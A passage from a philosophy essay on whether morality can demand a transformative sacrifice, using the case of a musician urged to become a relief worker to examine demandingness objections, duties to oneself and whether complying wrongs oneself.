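The evidence on giving is thinner. Most people who take the 10% Pledge have already decided that strangers matter, so their later opinions couldn't show that giving had changed them without a comparison with people who nearly signed. Giving away a tenth of a good income is also unlikely to change someone's life much, but living on $12,000 while her friends live on $60,000 very likely would change Ana's, because she couldn't join them for dinner or on tour.

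MacAskill worries about change in the other direction. Someone who takes a high-paying job to give the money away may pick up the values of rich colleagues and keep it. He suggests announcing the plan publicly, so that backing out would be embarrassing, or signing a legally binding deed. He wants to protect a young person's present values from the ones a career might give her, just as Ana wants to protect hers when she refuses.

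### Replies from those who make the demand

Consequentialists may deny that people have such rights. Silver expects this and doesn't try to refute them. Sobel (2007), in *The Impotence of the Demandingness Objection*, explains why the disagreement goes so deep. Joe has two healthy kidneys, and Sally will die without one of them. People say that requiring Joe to give her a kidney would be too demanding, but they don't say that a morality which lets him refuse is too demanding of Sally, although she loses far more. They must already think that the losses morality requires matter more than the losses it allows, which consequentialists deny. Sobel adds that people who complain of losing their rights are objecting that consequentialism doesn't recognise something they value, not that it makes them give up too much.

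If Sobel is right, Silver can't persuade a consequentialist by appealing to the right to refuse. He can still explain to people who already believe in rights why a demand may seem excessive even when meeting it would leave them happy.

Even for them, the right may not settle the matter. Singer meant his principle to appeal to people who aren't utilitarians, and readers can decide for themselves what has comparable moral importance. Suppose a man could pull a child from a burning car without danger, but knew that what he saw would leave him permanently less ambitious and more religious. Most people would say he ought to do it. If so, staying as one is matters less than a life, and less still than the many lives Ana might save. Ana's case differs from his mainly because other people could do the work and she could help in other ways. Singer thinks it irrelevant that others could help if they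 aren't going to, but he allows that what they will actually do matters.

A second reply is that affluent people have already forfeited the right. On this view, Ana is complicit in harming the world's poor because she benefits from the trade rules and governments that keep them poor. Silver concedes that if the charge is true, an appeal to the right may "fall flat". He concedes too much, because a person who wrongs others, as with the bully, loses protection only against measures that address the wrong. If Ana owned shares in a mine that poisoned a river, she might have to sell them and help pay for clean water, but she could do both without giving up her love of music.

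The main defenders of the charge don't ask for more than this. The philosopher Thomas Pogge thinks that affluent people harm the poor by upholding the present global order. Koltonski points out that, on Pogge's view, their resulting duties are to seek reform and to do a fair share in reducing the harm. Richard Miller, who stresses the power of the United States, asks its citizens for political effort that isn't especially demanding.

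A third reply is that becoming a better person is itself a transformation. A rich man who has never cared about anyone outside his family might learn what it is like to care about strangers if he spent a month in a famine hospital, and his priorities would change for good. If he has a right not to undergo transformative experiences, he seems to have a right to remain callous. Silver seems bound to accept this, since the man may never have cheated or hurt anyone and so wouldn't have forfeited the right as a bully does. But Silver adds that people often should embrace change even though they have no duty to.

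Silver's answer works against other people, such as the rich man's daughter, who may not trick him into the hospital, but it is much weaker against morality. If the man ought to care about strangers, he can't reply that he has always been someone who doesn't, since that is the fault he ought to correct. He could perhaps meet Singer's demand without changing, by sending the money and feeling nothing. But that wouldn't be enough for beneficence as Cullity defines it, which is furthering other people's welfare out of concern for their welfare.

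Ana isn't like this man. She has no moral defect that relief work would cure, unless it is a defect to love anything as much as she loves music while people are dying. Singer might say it is, at least in present conditions. Without a premise like that, the growth objection applies to her only weakly.

### A duty that ought not to exist

Koltonski suggests that Singer may be right that morality demands almost everything of affluent people, and that Singer's critics may also be right that these people are entitled to lives of their own. His main example is a person of twenty who suddenly becomes the sole carer of a disabled brother or sister. In a place with a minimal welfare state, which he labels "Alabama", she may have to leave university, give up any plan to be a musician, and take a dull, steady job that pays for the care. In "Norway", public programmes pay for and provide much of the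 care, so she can become a musician, though she still has to fight officials and check that the staff do their work properly.

She has a duty to her brother in both places, and in Alabama she really must take the dull job. But Alabama could have made this unnecessary, and Koltonski concludes that the state wrongs her as well as her brother. Koltonski describes her as dominated by duty, meaning that what she must do leaves hardly any room for what she cares about. He borrows an example from the political philosopher Michael Walzer, in which a soldier's country is invaded. The soldier has a duty to fight, so the invader has taken over his life even before the fighting starts. If he had no such duty, the invader wouldn't have wronged him in this way.

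Koltonski thinks that affluent people are in a similar position. If the Extreme Demand is true, it is because the world's institutions neither prevent desperate need nor respond to it well. Those responsible wrong both the poor and people like Ana. It may seem indecent for a comfortable musician to call herself a victim of world poverty. Koltonski replies that the musician bears very little of the responsibility, and that we can see there is a wrong without dividing up the blame. When a state fails to protect a minority from violence, for instance, we can see the wrong even though it is hard to say how much is the fault of the police, the government or the voters.

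The argument is more convincing for the carer than for Ana. Alabama has a government that could pay for nurses, whereas no single body is responsible for rescuing people after every earthquake. But Koltonski's argument requires only that adequate institutions are possible and that nothing more important prevents them. Governments could enforce building codes and pay for a standing relief corps, and if they did, Ana's friend would have much less to ask of her.

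The wrong Koltonski describes differs from the one Silver describes. The carer in Alabama may love music as much at fifty as she did at twenty, so she may not have been transformed at all, but she was still wronged because she had no room to choose another life. Even if she came to love the dull job, she could complain that she had had no other decent choice, and so could Walzer's soldier, even if he believed in the cause. Someone in Norway who chose to look after her brother full time might lead the same life without having been wronged. Ana could suffer both wrongs, but the one Koltonski describes doesn't depend on any disputed right to stay the same.

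On Koltonski's account, though, Ana would still have to go if the duty were real. She would only have a grievance, mostly against governments. That grievance may also suggest another way to help. Eskelinen's *Living with the extreme demand* reports that critics have called Singer naive for expecting charity to end extreme poverty without deep political change. Ana might do more by campaigning for a relief corps than by joining a relief team.

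### Being required to change and being told to

Singer separates what we should require of others from what we ourselves ought to do. In reply to the worry that people would give up on morality altogether if its demands were too great, he said that this might affect which rules to preach, but not what each person should do. The distinction also fits Silver's view of Sarah Connor.

Carbonell ties obligation more closely to what others may demand. She thinks that saying someone is morally obligated to do something partly means that others can legitimately demand it and hold that person accountable for not doing it. If that is right, and nobody may demand that Connor have the child, then Connor has no obligation to have it, however good her reasons to do so.

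But a demand can be legitimate from some people and by some means, and not from or by others. Roz's colleagues may blame her for leaving, and perhaps tell her so, but they may not ask the French department to withdraw her place. Cullity thinks respect for other people includes accepting that they are entitled to refuse to be "used in the service of others' welfare". He also points out that respect can become too demanding if we add up every small restraint that would protect someone's freedom. So Ana can't expect her friend never to mention earthquakes.

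If Ana read Singer alone and concluded that she ought to go, nobody would have pressed her, so no claim she has against other people would be at stake. She would have to decide whether the argument was sound. On Singer's strong principle, she should do whatever would prevent the most suffering, which might be relief work, earning and giving more, or politics. Her friend would have to show that relief work would prevent the most, even allowing for the recruit who would otherwise go in her place. If she accepts a more moderate view, such as Cullity's, she probably owes a good deal of money or time, but she can give it without taking up a life that would replace her values. Her friend may tell her he thinks this isn't enough, but so far he has given her no figures.

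## Whether a person who complies wrongs themselves

Suppose Ana's friend comes back with good figures that convince her she ought to go, and she goes. Silver ends his paper by claiming that when a moral demand requires a transformative experience, someone who meets it may violate a duty of self-respect. Perhaps she has to do it all the same, he writes, "but the violation should be acknowledged". Koltonski thinks that when duty takes over someone's life, other people wrong that person, whereas Silver suggests that Ana would wrong herself.

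He says this cautiously, and it depends on his earlier suggestion, also qualified with a "perhaps", that the right to refuse is a claim each person has on herself. If the right is only a claim against other people, Ana can't violate it by going, just as she can't trespass in her own flat.

According to Silver's footnote, only a capricious change fails in self-respect, but Ana is going in order to save lives. If the footnote describes the whole duty, she hasn't violated it and has nothing to acknowledge. So either she owes herself more than the footnote suggests, or people can fail in self-respect even when they change for a serious reason. Both assume that people can owe themselves something, which many philosophers have denied.

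### The puzzle about releasing oneself

The best-known argument against duties to oneself comes from Marcus Singer, an American philosopher who should not be confused with the Peter Singer of the drowning child. As Muñoz sets it out in *The Paradox of Duties to Oneself*, his 1959 argument has three premises:

1. If A has a duty to B, then B has a right against A.
2. If B has a right against A, B can give it up and so release A from the duty.
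3. Nobody can release himself from a duty.

Now let A and B both be Ana. The first two premises imply that she could release herself from any duty she had to herself, and the third rules out duties of that kind. If she owes Ben fifty dollars, he can cancel the debt but she can't. If she owed the fifty dollars to herself, she could cancel the debt whenever she wanted to spend the money, so it's hard to see what the debt would require of her.

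The argument does not apply to duties that merely concern oneself. Ana may have a duty to look after her hands because her quartet depends on them, but she owes that to the quartet. Marcus Singer thought that when people say they owe it to themselves to take a holiday, they only mean, emphatically, that they have every right to take one and would be foolish not to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself*, the legal scholar Anita Allen replies by asking why we shouldn't suppose that people mean what they say. Accepting humiliation to fit in with a group, for instance, strikes many people as worse than foolish, even if it harms nobody else.

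The most popular reply to Singer is that duties to oneself aren't like debts. Followers of Kant distinguish duties that other people can enforce, such as repaying a loan, from duties to care about the right things for the right reasons. Ben can release Ana from repaying a loan, but not from respecting him. If all duties to oneself are of the second kind, Singer's second premise doesn't apply to them. Muñoz objects that a "duty" nobody may demand or enforce is closer to moral advice. The Kantian reply would also be too weak for Silver, who suggests that Ana has a claim on herself.

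### Different standpoints within one life

The philosopher Paul Schofield has tried to show that duties to oneself can be binding because a person occupies different standpoints over time. A young man who smokes heavily may have lung cancer at sixty. If he does, he will occupy a standpoint with its own interests and feelings, and from it he could fairly demand that his younger self stop smoking. Only someone who occupies that standpoint could withdraw the demand, so the young man can't yet release himself from the duty, although Schofield thinks he and the patient are the same person.

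On Schofield's account, whether Ana wrongs herself by complying depends on what she could later demand. If her friend is right that she would be glad she became a relief worker, she would have no complaint at sixty. The account therefore does very little to protect Ana from making herself into a different person, though it does protect her from making herself miserable.

It does restrict how she may go. In Parfit's full story, the young Russian socialist makes sure he won't be able to spend his fortune on conservative causes if his ideals fade. Schofield thinks the socialist wrongs his older self by taking away that choice. Ana would do something similar if she signed an irrevocable thirty-year contract because she was afraid of changing her mind.

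Schofield's theory faces two serious difficulties here. In *Duties to Oneself and Their Alleged Incoherence*, Kanygina (2021) imagines a boy of fifteen who won't exercise and is mildly overweight at sixty. We want to say that he wronged the sixty-year-old. But if he had exercised, that sixty-year-old's standpoint would never have existed, because a fitter man with a different outlook would have taken his place. In *Binding Oneself*, Schaab considers the reply that both older men would have wanted to be fit, so the boy harmed an interest that was going to exist anyway, but points out that this fails when the choice itself determines what the person will later want. Ana's choice does determine this, so Schofield's theory is weakest for transformative choices.

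The other difficulty concerns trade-offs. Kanygina imagines an operation that would cause a patient 100 units of pain now and prevent 600 units spread over the rest of her life. We can divide that later life into ten standpoints, each of which would be spared 60 units. If the standpoints had claims against one another as separate people do, we would compare those claims one at a time, and the patient's present standpoint would have a stronger complaint than any later one. She would then have no duty to have the operation, and having it would be a kind of generosity, but most people would think it was just sensible. Schofield answers that he hasn't said how demanding these duties are. As Schaab notes, he would then have to explain why they are so much weaker than duties to other people, when the comparison with other people was supposed to make sense of them.

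### Rights that people can waive against themselves

Muñoz rejects Singer's third premise instead. Hobbes argued that a sovereign can't be bound by his own laws because he can repeal them whenever he likes. G. A. Cohen answered that the sovereign is bound until he actually repeals them. Muñoz extends Cohen's point to duties generally. A student enrolled in a class, for example, has to attend until she signs the form to drop it, even though she could sign it at any time.

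Hobbes's principle also has a form in deontic logic, the logic of duty and permission. If ◊ means "it is permissible that", the principle is

◊◊p → ◊p

or, roughly, if Ana may make something permissible, then it is permissible already. Muñoz gives a counterexample. He may ask his neighbour Carol for permission to ride her bicycle, and if she agrees he may ride it. It doesn't follow that he may ride it without asking. So it isn't a truth of logic that people who can free themselves are already free.

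Muñoz and Baron-Schmitt argue in *Wronging Oneself* that each person has the same basic rights against herself as against anyone else. They admit that this sounds absurd at first, because pouring hot coffee into a stranger's mouth violates the stranger's rights, while people drink their own coffee every morning without wronging anyone. They reply that when a person decides to drink the coffee, she waives her right against having it poured into her mouth. If her hands are injured and she and another person decide together that the other will pour coffee for her, they waive the right in much the same way. In both cases, everyone the coffee affects has taken part in the decision.

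Muñoz thinks a right that disappears as soon as its holder decides to act against it can still explain why people may favour themselves. In one case, Amanda can save a stranger called Bert only by crushing her own arm. Saving him would be best, but she may refuse, because the arm is hers and she isn't willing. If she is willing, she has waived the right and may go ahead, so the sacrifice is optional. Ana could similarly tell her friend that the life he wants is hers and that she hasn't agreed to give it. She wouldn't have to claim that her music matters more than other people's lives.

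Schaab finds this circular, because Amanda still has the right only because she is unwilling, yet she appeals to the right to justify being unwilling. Muñoz replies that Amanda is defending a decision to somebody else, not deliberating about what to do, so she only has to show that the decision was good enough. Schaab answers that showing that her decision not to waive the right was good enough is the same as showing that her refusal was good enough.

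The objection seems right about whether Ana ought to be willing, because "I'm not willing" doesn't answer that question. But it is a good answer to a surgeon who wants her kidney, or to a friend who has hidden her instrument. So Muñoz's argument better explains what others may not do to Ana than why morality can't require her to go.

Silver also can't adopt this version of the claim on oneself and still have Ana's duty to herself weigh against the interests of strangers, as he wants. Muñoz concedes that a duty she can waive just by deciding gives her no reason to comply with it. He thinks a consideration can be a reason against going only if it would still count if she went, and this duty wouldn't, because she waives it by deciding to go.

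### If Ana agrees, has she released herself?

On Muñoz and Baron-Schmitt's account, a musician who goes freely and knowingly has waived her right, and nobody wrongs her. This leaves almost no room for what Silver describes. One person can justifiably override another's refusal, but as Muñoz and Baron-Schmitt observe, nobody can override her own will. If Ana's decision to go is sound, it waives the right. If it is unsound, because she was drunk or badly misinformed, she may wrong herself, but only by mistake. Silver's claim requires that she decide soberly, for good reasons, and still wrong herself. There are several ways to argue for this result, and one way to argue that it is not needed.

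#### Agreeing under moral pressure is no release

Kanygina argues that people release themselves from a duty to themselves only when they do so autonomously, in a way they endorse on reflection. In one of her examples, an insecure medical student injects himself with an experimental drug in a fit of bravado, hoping to impress senior colleagues even though he knows they won't admire it. The leading scientist on the project injects herself with the same drug, knowing the risks, because she can't bear to wait for a volunteer when a breakthrough seems so close. Kanygina thinks the scientist releases herself from her duty not to harm herself for nothing, while the student violates his.

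Ana could give in as the student did. Her friend has rung every evening for a month, and she finally says yes because she can't stand another call, though she still thinks she should stay. On Kanygina's account, she has not released herself, and she would have some reason to feel guilty afterwards, much as a diabetic might after telling herself that one more piece of cake couldn't hurt.

But pressure doesn't always have this effect. Kanygina also imagines committing herself to an artist's career and finding the outside pressure unbearable, though it remains her dream job. She thinks she could then justifiably release herself from the commitment. The difference seems to depend on whether the person has concluded that the career is no longer worth the strain, or has given in while still thinking it is.

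People do many things freely because they believe they have to. Someone defending Silver's claim might say that moral conviction is itself a kind of pressure, so if Ana believes that she must go, perhaps she has no real choice and can't consent. But then a man who gives his brother a kidney because he thinks he ought to wouldn't have consented either, and the surgeon would be assaulting him. The view that pressure prevents release is therefore plausible for the evening phone calls, but anyone who holds it has to accept that Ana doesn't wrong herself by going once the argument has convinced her.

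The false belief that one has no right to refuse does spoil a decision. Thomas Hill, in *Servility and Self-Respect* (1973), describes a Deferential Wife who willingly buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants and sleeps with him whenever he likes. Hill thinks something is wrong with her agreement if she doesn't understand that she is entitled to refuse. Muñoz and Baron-Schmitt go further and argue that if she agrees only because she falsely believes she has to, she hasn't waived her rights. Her husband then wrongs her, and she also wrongs herself, though she may not be to blame for it.

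Ana is like the wife if she goes because she thinks her friend is entitled to her obedience, but not if she goes because she thinks she owes help to the people under the rubble and knows that nobody may drag her there. If she is mistaken about that duty, Muñoz and Baron-Schmitt's reasoning seems to imply that she too has failed to waive her right, since she would be going only because of a false moral belief. This is harsh on people who do more good than they have to. One could soften it by saying that ignorance of one's own right to decide invalidates a waiver, but an honest overestimate of other people's claims doesn't.

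Ana also doesn't wrong herself merely by deciding without knowing what relief work will be like. If she did, everyone who went through a transformative experience would wrong herself, including a woman who had wanted a baby for ten years. But Ana could wrong herself by being careless. Muñoz and Baron-Schmitt count people who negligently harm themselves as clear cases of self-wronging, and Ana would be negligent if she left without asking whether the organisation looks after its staff.

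#### The duty is one that nobody can waive

Hill's essay also suggests a duty that no agreement could cancel. Besides the wife, he describes a Black man who defers to whites and a Self-Deprecator so ashamed of himself that he is content to be used by others. All three may be happy, but Hill thinks they either don't understand their rights or don't value them as they should. He argues that other people still owe a person some respect, however willing she is to accept humiliation. She can give up her house or her free time, but not her moral standing, and part of self-respect is taking that standing seriously.

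Muñoz is open to duties that can't be waived, and suggests that some acts, such as killing a person for fun, may be too grave for consent to make them right, whether the victim is someone else or oneself. But it would be absurd if the duty Ana can't waive were a duty to stay as she is. She would then wrong herself by going even if she had dreamed of relief work since childhood, and every willing parent would wrong themselves by having a child. Silver accepts in a footnote that people also have a right to change, which rules out such a duty.

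The unwaivable duty must therefore be narrower, perhaps a duty to give weight to the life she has made when she decides whether to leave it. This fits both Hill and the footnote about caprice, and it explains how someone can fail in self-respect while changing for an excellent reason. Suppose Ana says, "I'm only a musician, so what I want hardly matters", and leaves. The lives she will save are a good reason to go, but she hasn't weighed anything against them. She resembles the Self-Deprecator, and she would have shown the same failing if she had gone to help her friend move house.

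Anyone who accepts this has to give up part of Silver's closing claim. If Ana weighs her life in music and concludes that the need is greater, she has done what self-respect requires, so she does not wrong herself by complying. Any fault lies in how she decides, and it may not be a wrong in the strict sense, since Hill denied that servile people violate their own rights.

#### She wrongs an earlier or another self

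At twenty, Ana turned down easier careers and practised six hours a day. We naturally feel that if she walks away from all this, she owes something to her younger self. Silver would then have someone who hasn't agreed and whom Ana could wrong. Past selves also avoid Kanygina's problem, since nothing Ana does now can change which past she had.

But Ana's younger self can't release her. As Schaab points out, a past self would have to waive the duty before there was anyone for it to bind. If Ana swore at twenty never to give up music, and nobody can now release her, the vow binds her at thirty-five, at fifty and after a stroke. By the same reasoning, a woman who joined a cult at nineteen would owe it to her younger self to remain. Those who hold this view could limit it to past selves whose choices were wise, but then the wisdom of the choice gives Ana her reason to keep to it, and her younger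 self has no independent authority.

Schaab has a better candidate. Ana has several practical identities, such as musician, daughter and friend. These are ways of thinking about who she is, and each comes with its own ends. On Schaab's view, she can make demands on herself as any of these, and only reasons available from that same standpoint can release her. A philosopher who owes it to himself as a philosopher to finish a paper can't excuse himself because he wants to play video games. As a musician, Ana might release herself if she had lost her hearing, or had come to feel that she had nothing more to give to music. The need for field hospitals isn't a reason she has as a musician, so she might decide, all things considered, to go without having released herself from that standpoint.

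This account comes closest to what Silver describes, a considered decision that still leaves a claim unmet. But Kanygina thinks such accounts exaggerate how divided people are, since most of us try to fit our different commitments together. Schaab allows for this by suggesting that someone's identities may sometimes work like a team and decide jointly, but if Ana's do so, the unmet claim disappears. Kanygina also asks what makes a demand from an identity legitimate. A gambler could make demands on himself as a gambler, and few people would say that he owes himself another night of gambling. If music has a claim on Ana and gambling has none on him, that is presumably because her life in music is worth something. But Silver wanted the right to hold however good or bad a life is.

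#### There is a loss but no wrong

Aristotle held that nobody suffers injustice voluntarily. On this view, Ana may lose something precious by going, and may grieve for it, but she does not wrong herself, just as a woman does not wrong herself by selling her childhood home to pay for her son's operation. This is the simplest answer, and it is probably correct in most cases.

Those who think there are only losses must still account for cases in which people seem right to blame themselves. Schaab describes Francis, a painter who destroys his masterpiece to win the approval of his contemptuous older brother, who has ridiculed it, and then blames himself. On their view, Francis was foolish, or he wronged people who would have loved the picture. That doesn't seem to capture his shame at treating his own work as worthless because his brother sneered at it. Ana would be like Francis if she gave up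 music because her friend sneers at musicians. But if she gives it up because people are dying, and has thought about what she is giving up, she suffers a loss without wronging herself.

### Changing by one's own efforts

So far Ana has made one decision, and the change has followed. The American philosopher Agnes Callard, in *Aspiration* (2018), thinks people seldom acquire new values this way and instead work towards them. A student takes a course in music appreciation because she suspects classical music has something in it that she can't yet hear. She can't give the full reason for listening to a symphony, because only someone who already loved the music could. For now she may need the prospect of a good grade to keep listening, but she knows the grade isn't the point and that her present reasons stand in for better ones. Callard calls these reasons proleptic, meaning they anticipate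 a value the person doesn't yet fully grasp.

If the student comes to love music, she is responsible for the change because she kept trying to see what she was missing. Nobody imposed it on her, and it wasn't a side effect of something else she wanted. Callard's account also allows for help from other people, since someone who only half understands a value usually needs a teacher. Ana's friend could teach her by taking her to a training weekend, introducing her to colleagues and answering her questions, while leaving it to her to decide whether she had begun to see what he sees.

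A relief worker who had changed in this way would have a good answer to the charge that she had betrayed herself. Her old values would have helped form the new ones, and she could have stopped whenever the work seemed hollow to her. But aspiration fits only part of Ana's case. She already understands why it matters to pull people out of collapsed buildings, so she doesn't need to aspire to that value. She might aspire to her friend's steadiness, or to his way of caring for strangers. It is much harder to imagine her aspiring to stop loving music. If that happens, it will be a side effect of pursuing something else.

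She can resist this part of the change even if she welcomes the rest. She might keep a practice instrument at the base and play with whoever is there. If her love of music faded, it would be despite her efforts to keep it.

On Callard's account, an aspirant must have some glimpse of the value for herself. Ana's friend can demand that she board a plane, and perhaps morality can too, but Ana can't aspire simply because someone has told her to. If she goes with no sense that the life is worth living for the person who lives it, she isn't aspiring, however admirable she is. She will then have less part in shaping the woman she becomes, but this doesn't show that she wrongs herself, because a person may, for the sake of others, knowingly accept a change she doesn't want.

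Ana can meet the demand without wronging herself if she knows that the decision is hers, finds out what she reasonably can, gives her life in music real weight, and goes because she has concluded that she should, rather than to end an argument. She needn't be happy about it. Aspiration makes the result more fully her own but isn't required.

### Acknowledging what one has done to oneself

Silver doesn't explain what acknowledging the violation would involve. Between two people, it would usually mean an explanation, an apology and perhaps compensation. Muñoz leaves open whether people who infringe duties to themselves owe themselves compensation or should ask for their own forgiveness. Both ideas sound slightly comic, and Ana would be no richer if she paid herself for her lost career.

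The timing also makes self-forgiveness awkward. Before she leaves, she would have to forgive herself for something she is still doing. Ten years later she may be glad and think there was never anything to forgive. Guilt would also be out of place if she chose well, since Kanygina takes it as a sign that a person knew, at least dimly, that her reasons weren't good enough.

Some kinds of acknowledgement make sense even if Ana has suffered a loss and not a wrong. She can refuse to say that she lost nothing. Her friend first reassured her that she would soon stop missing music, and after ten years she could easily repeat this to the next recruit. It would be more honest for Ana to say that she gave up something good that she can no longer quite feel. Her friend could thank her for it instead of telling her how much happier she looks.

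Ana's sacrifice could also count when someone next asks her for something. If she takes her loss seriously, she will not accept the Extreme Demand, which ignores past sacrifices. When the organisation asks her to give up her leave as well, she can say that she has already given a great deal and keep the leave for playing.

The most useful acknowledgement may be one Ana makes before she goes. If Bailey is right, the relief worker she becomes may remember that she loved music but be unable to see why. While she still understands why she loves it, Ana could record the slow movement with her quartet and write down what she was trying to do in it and why three weeks was not too long to spend on the phrasing.
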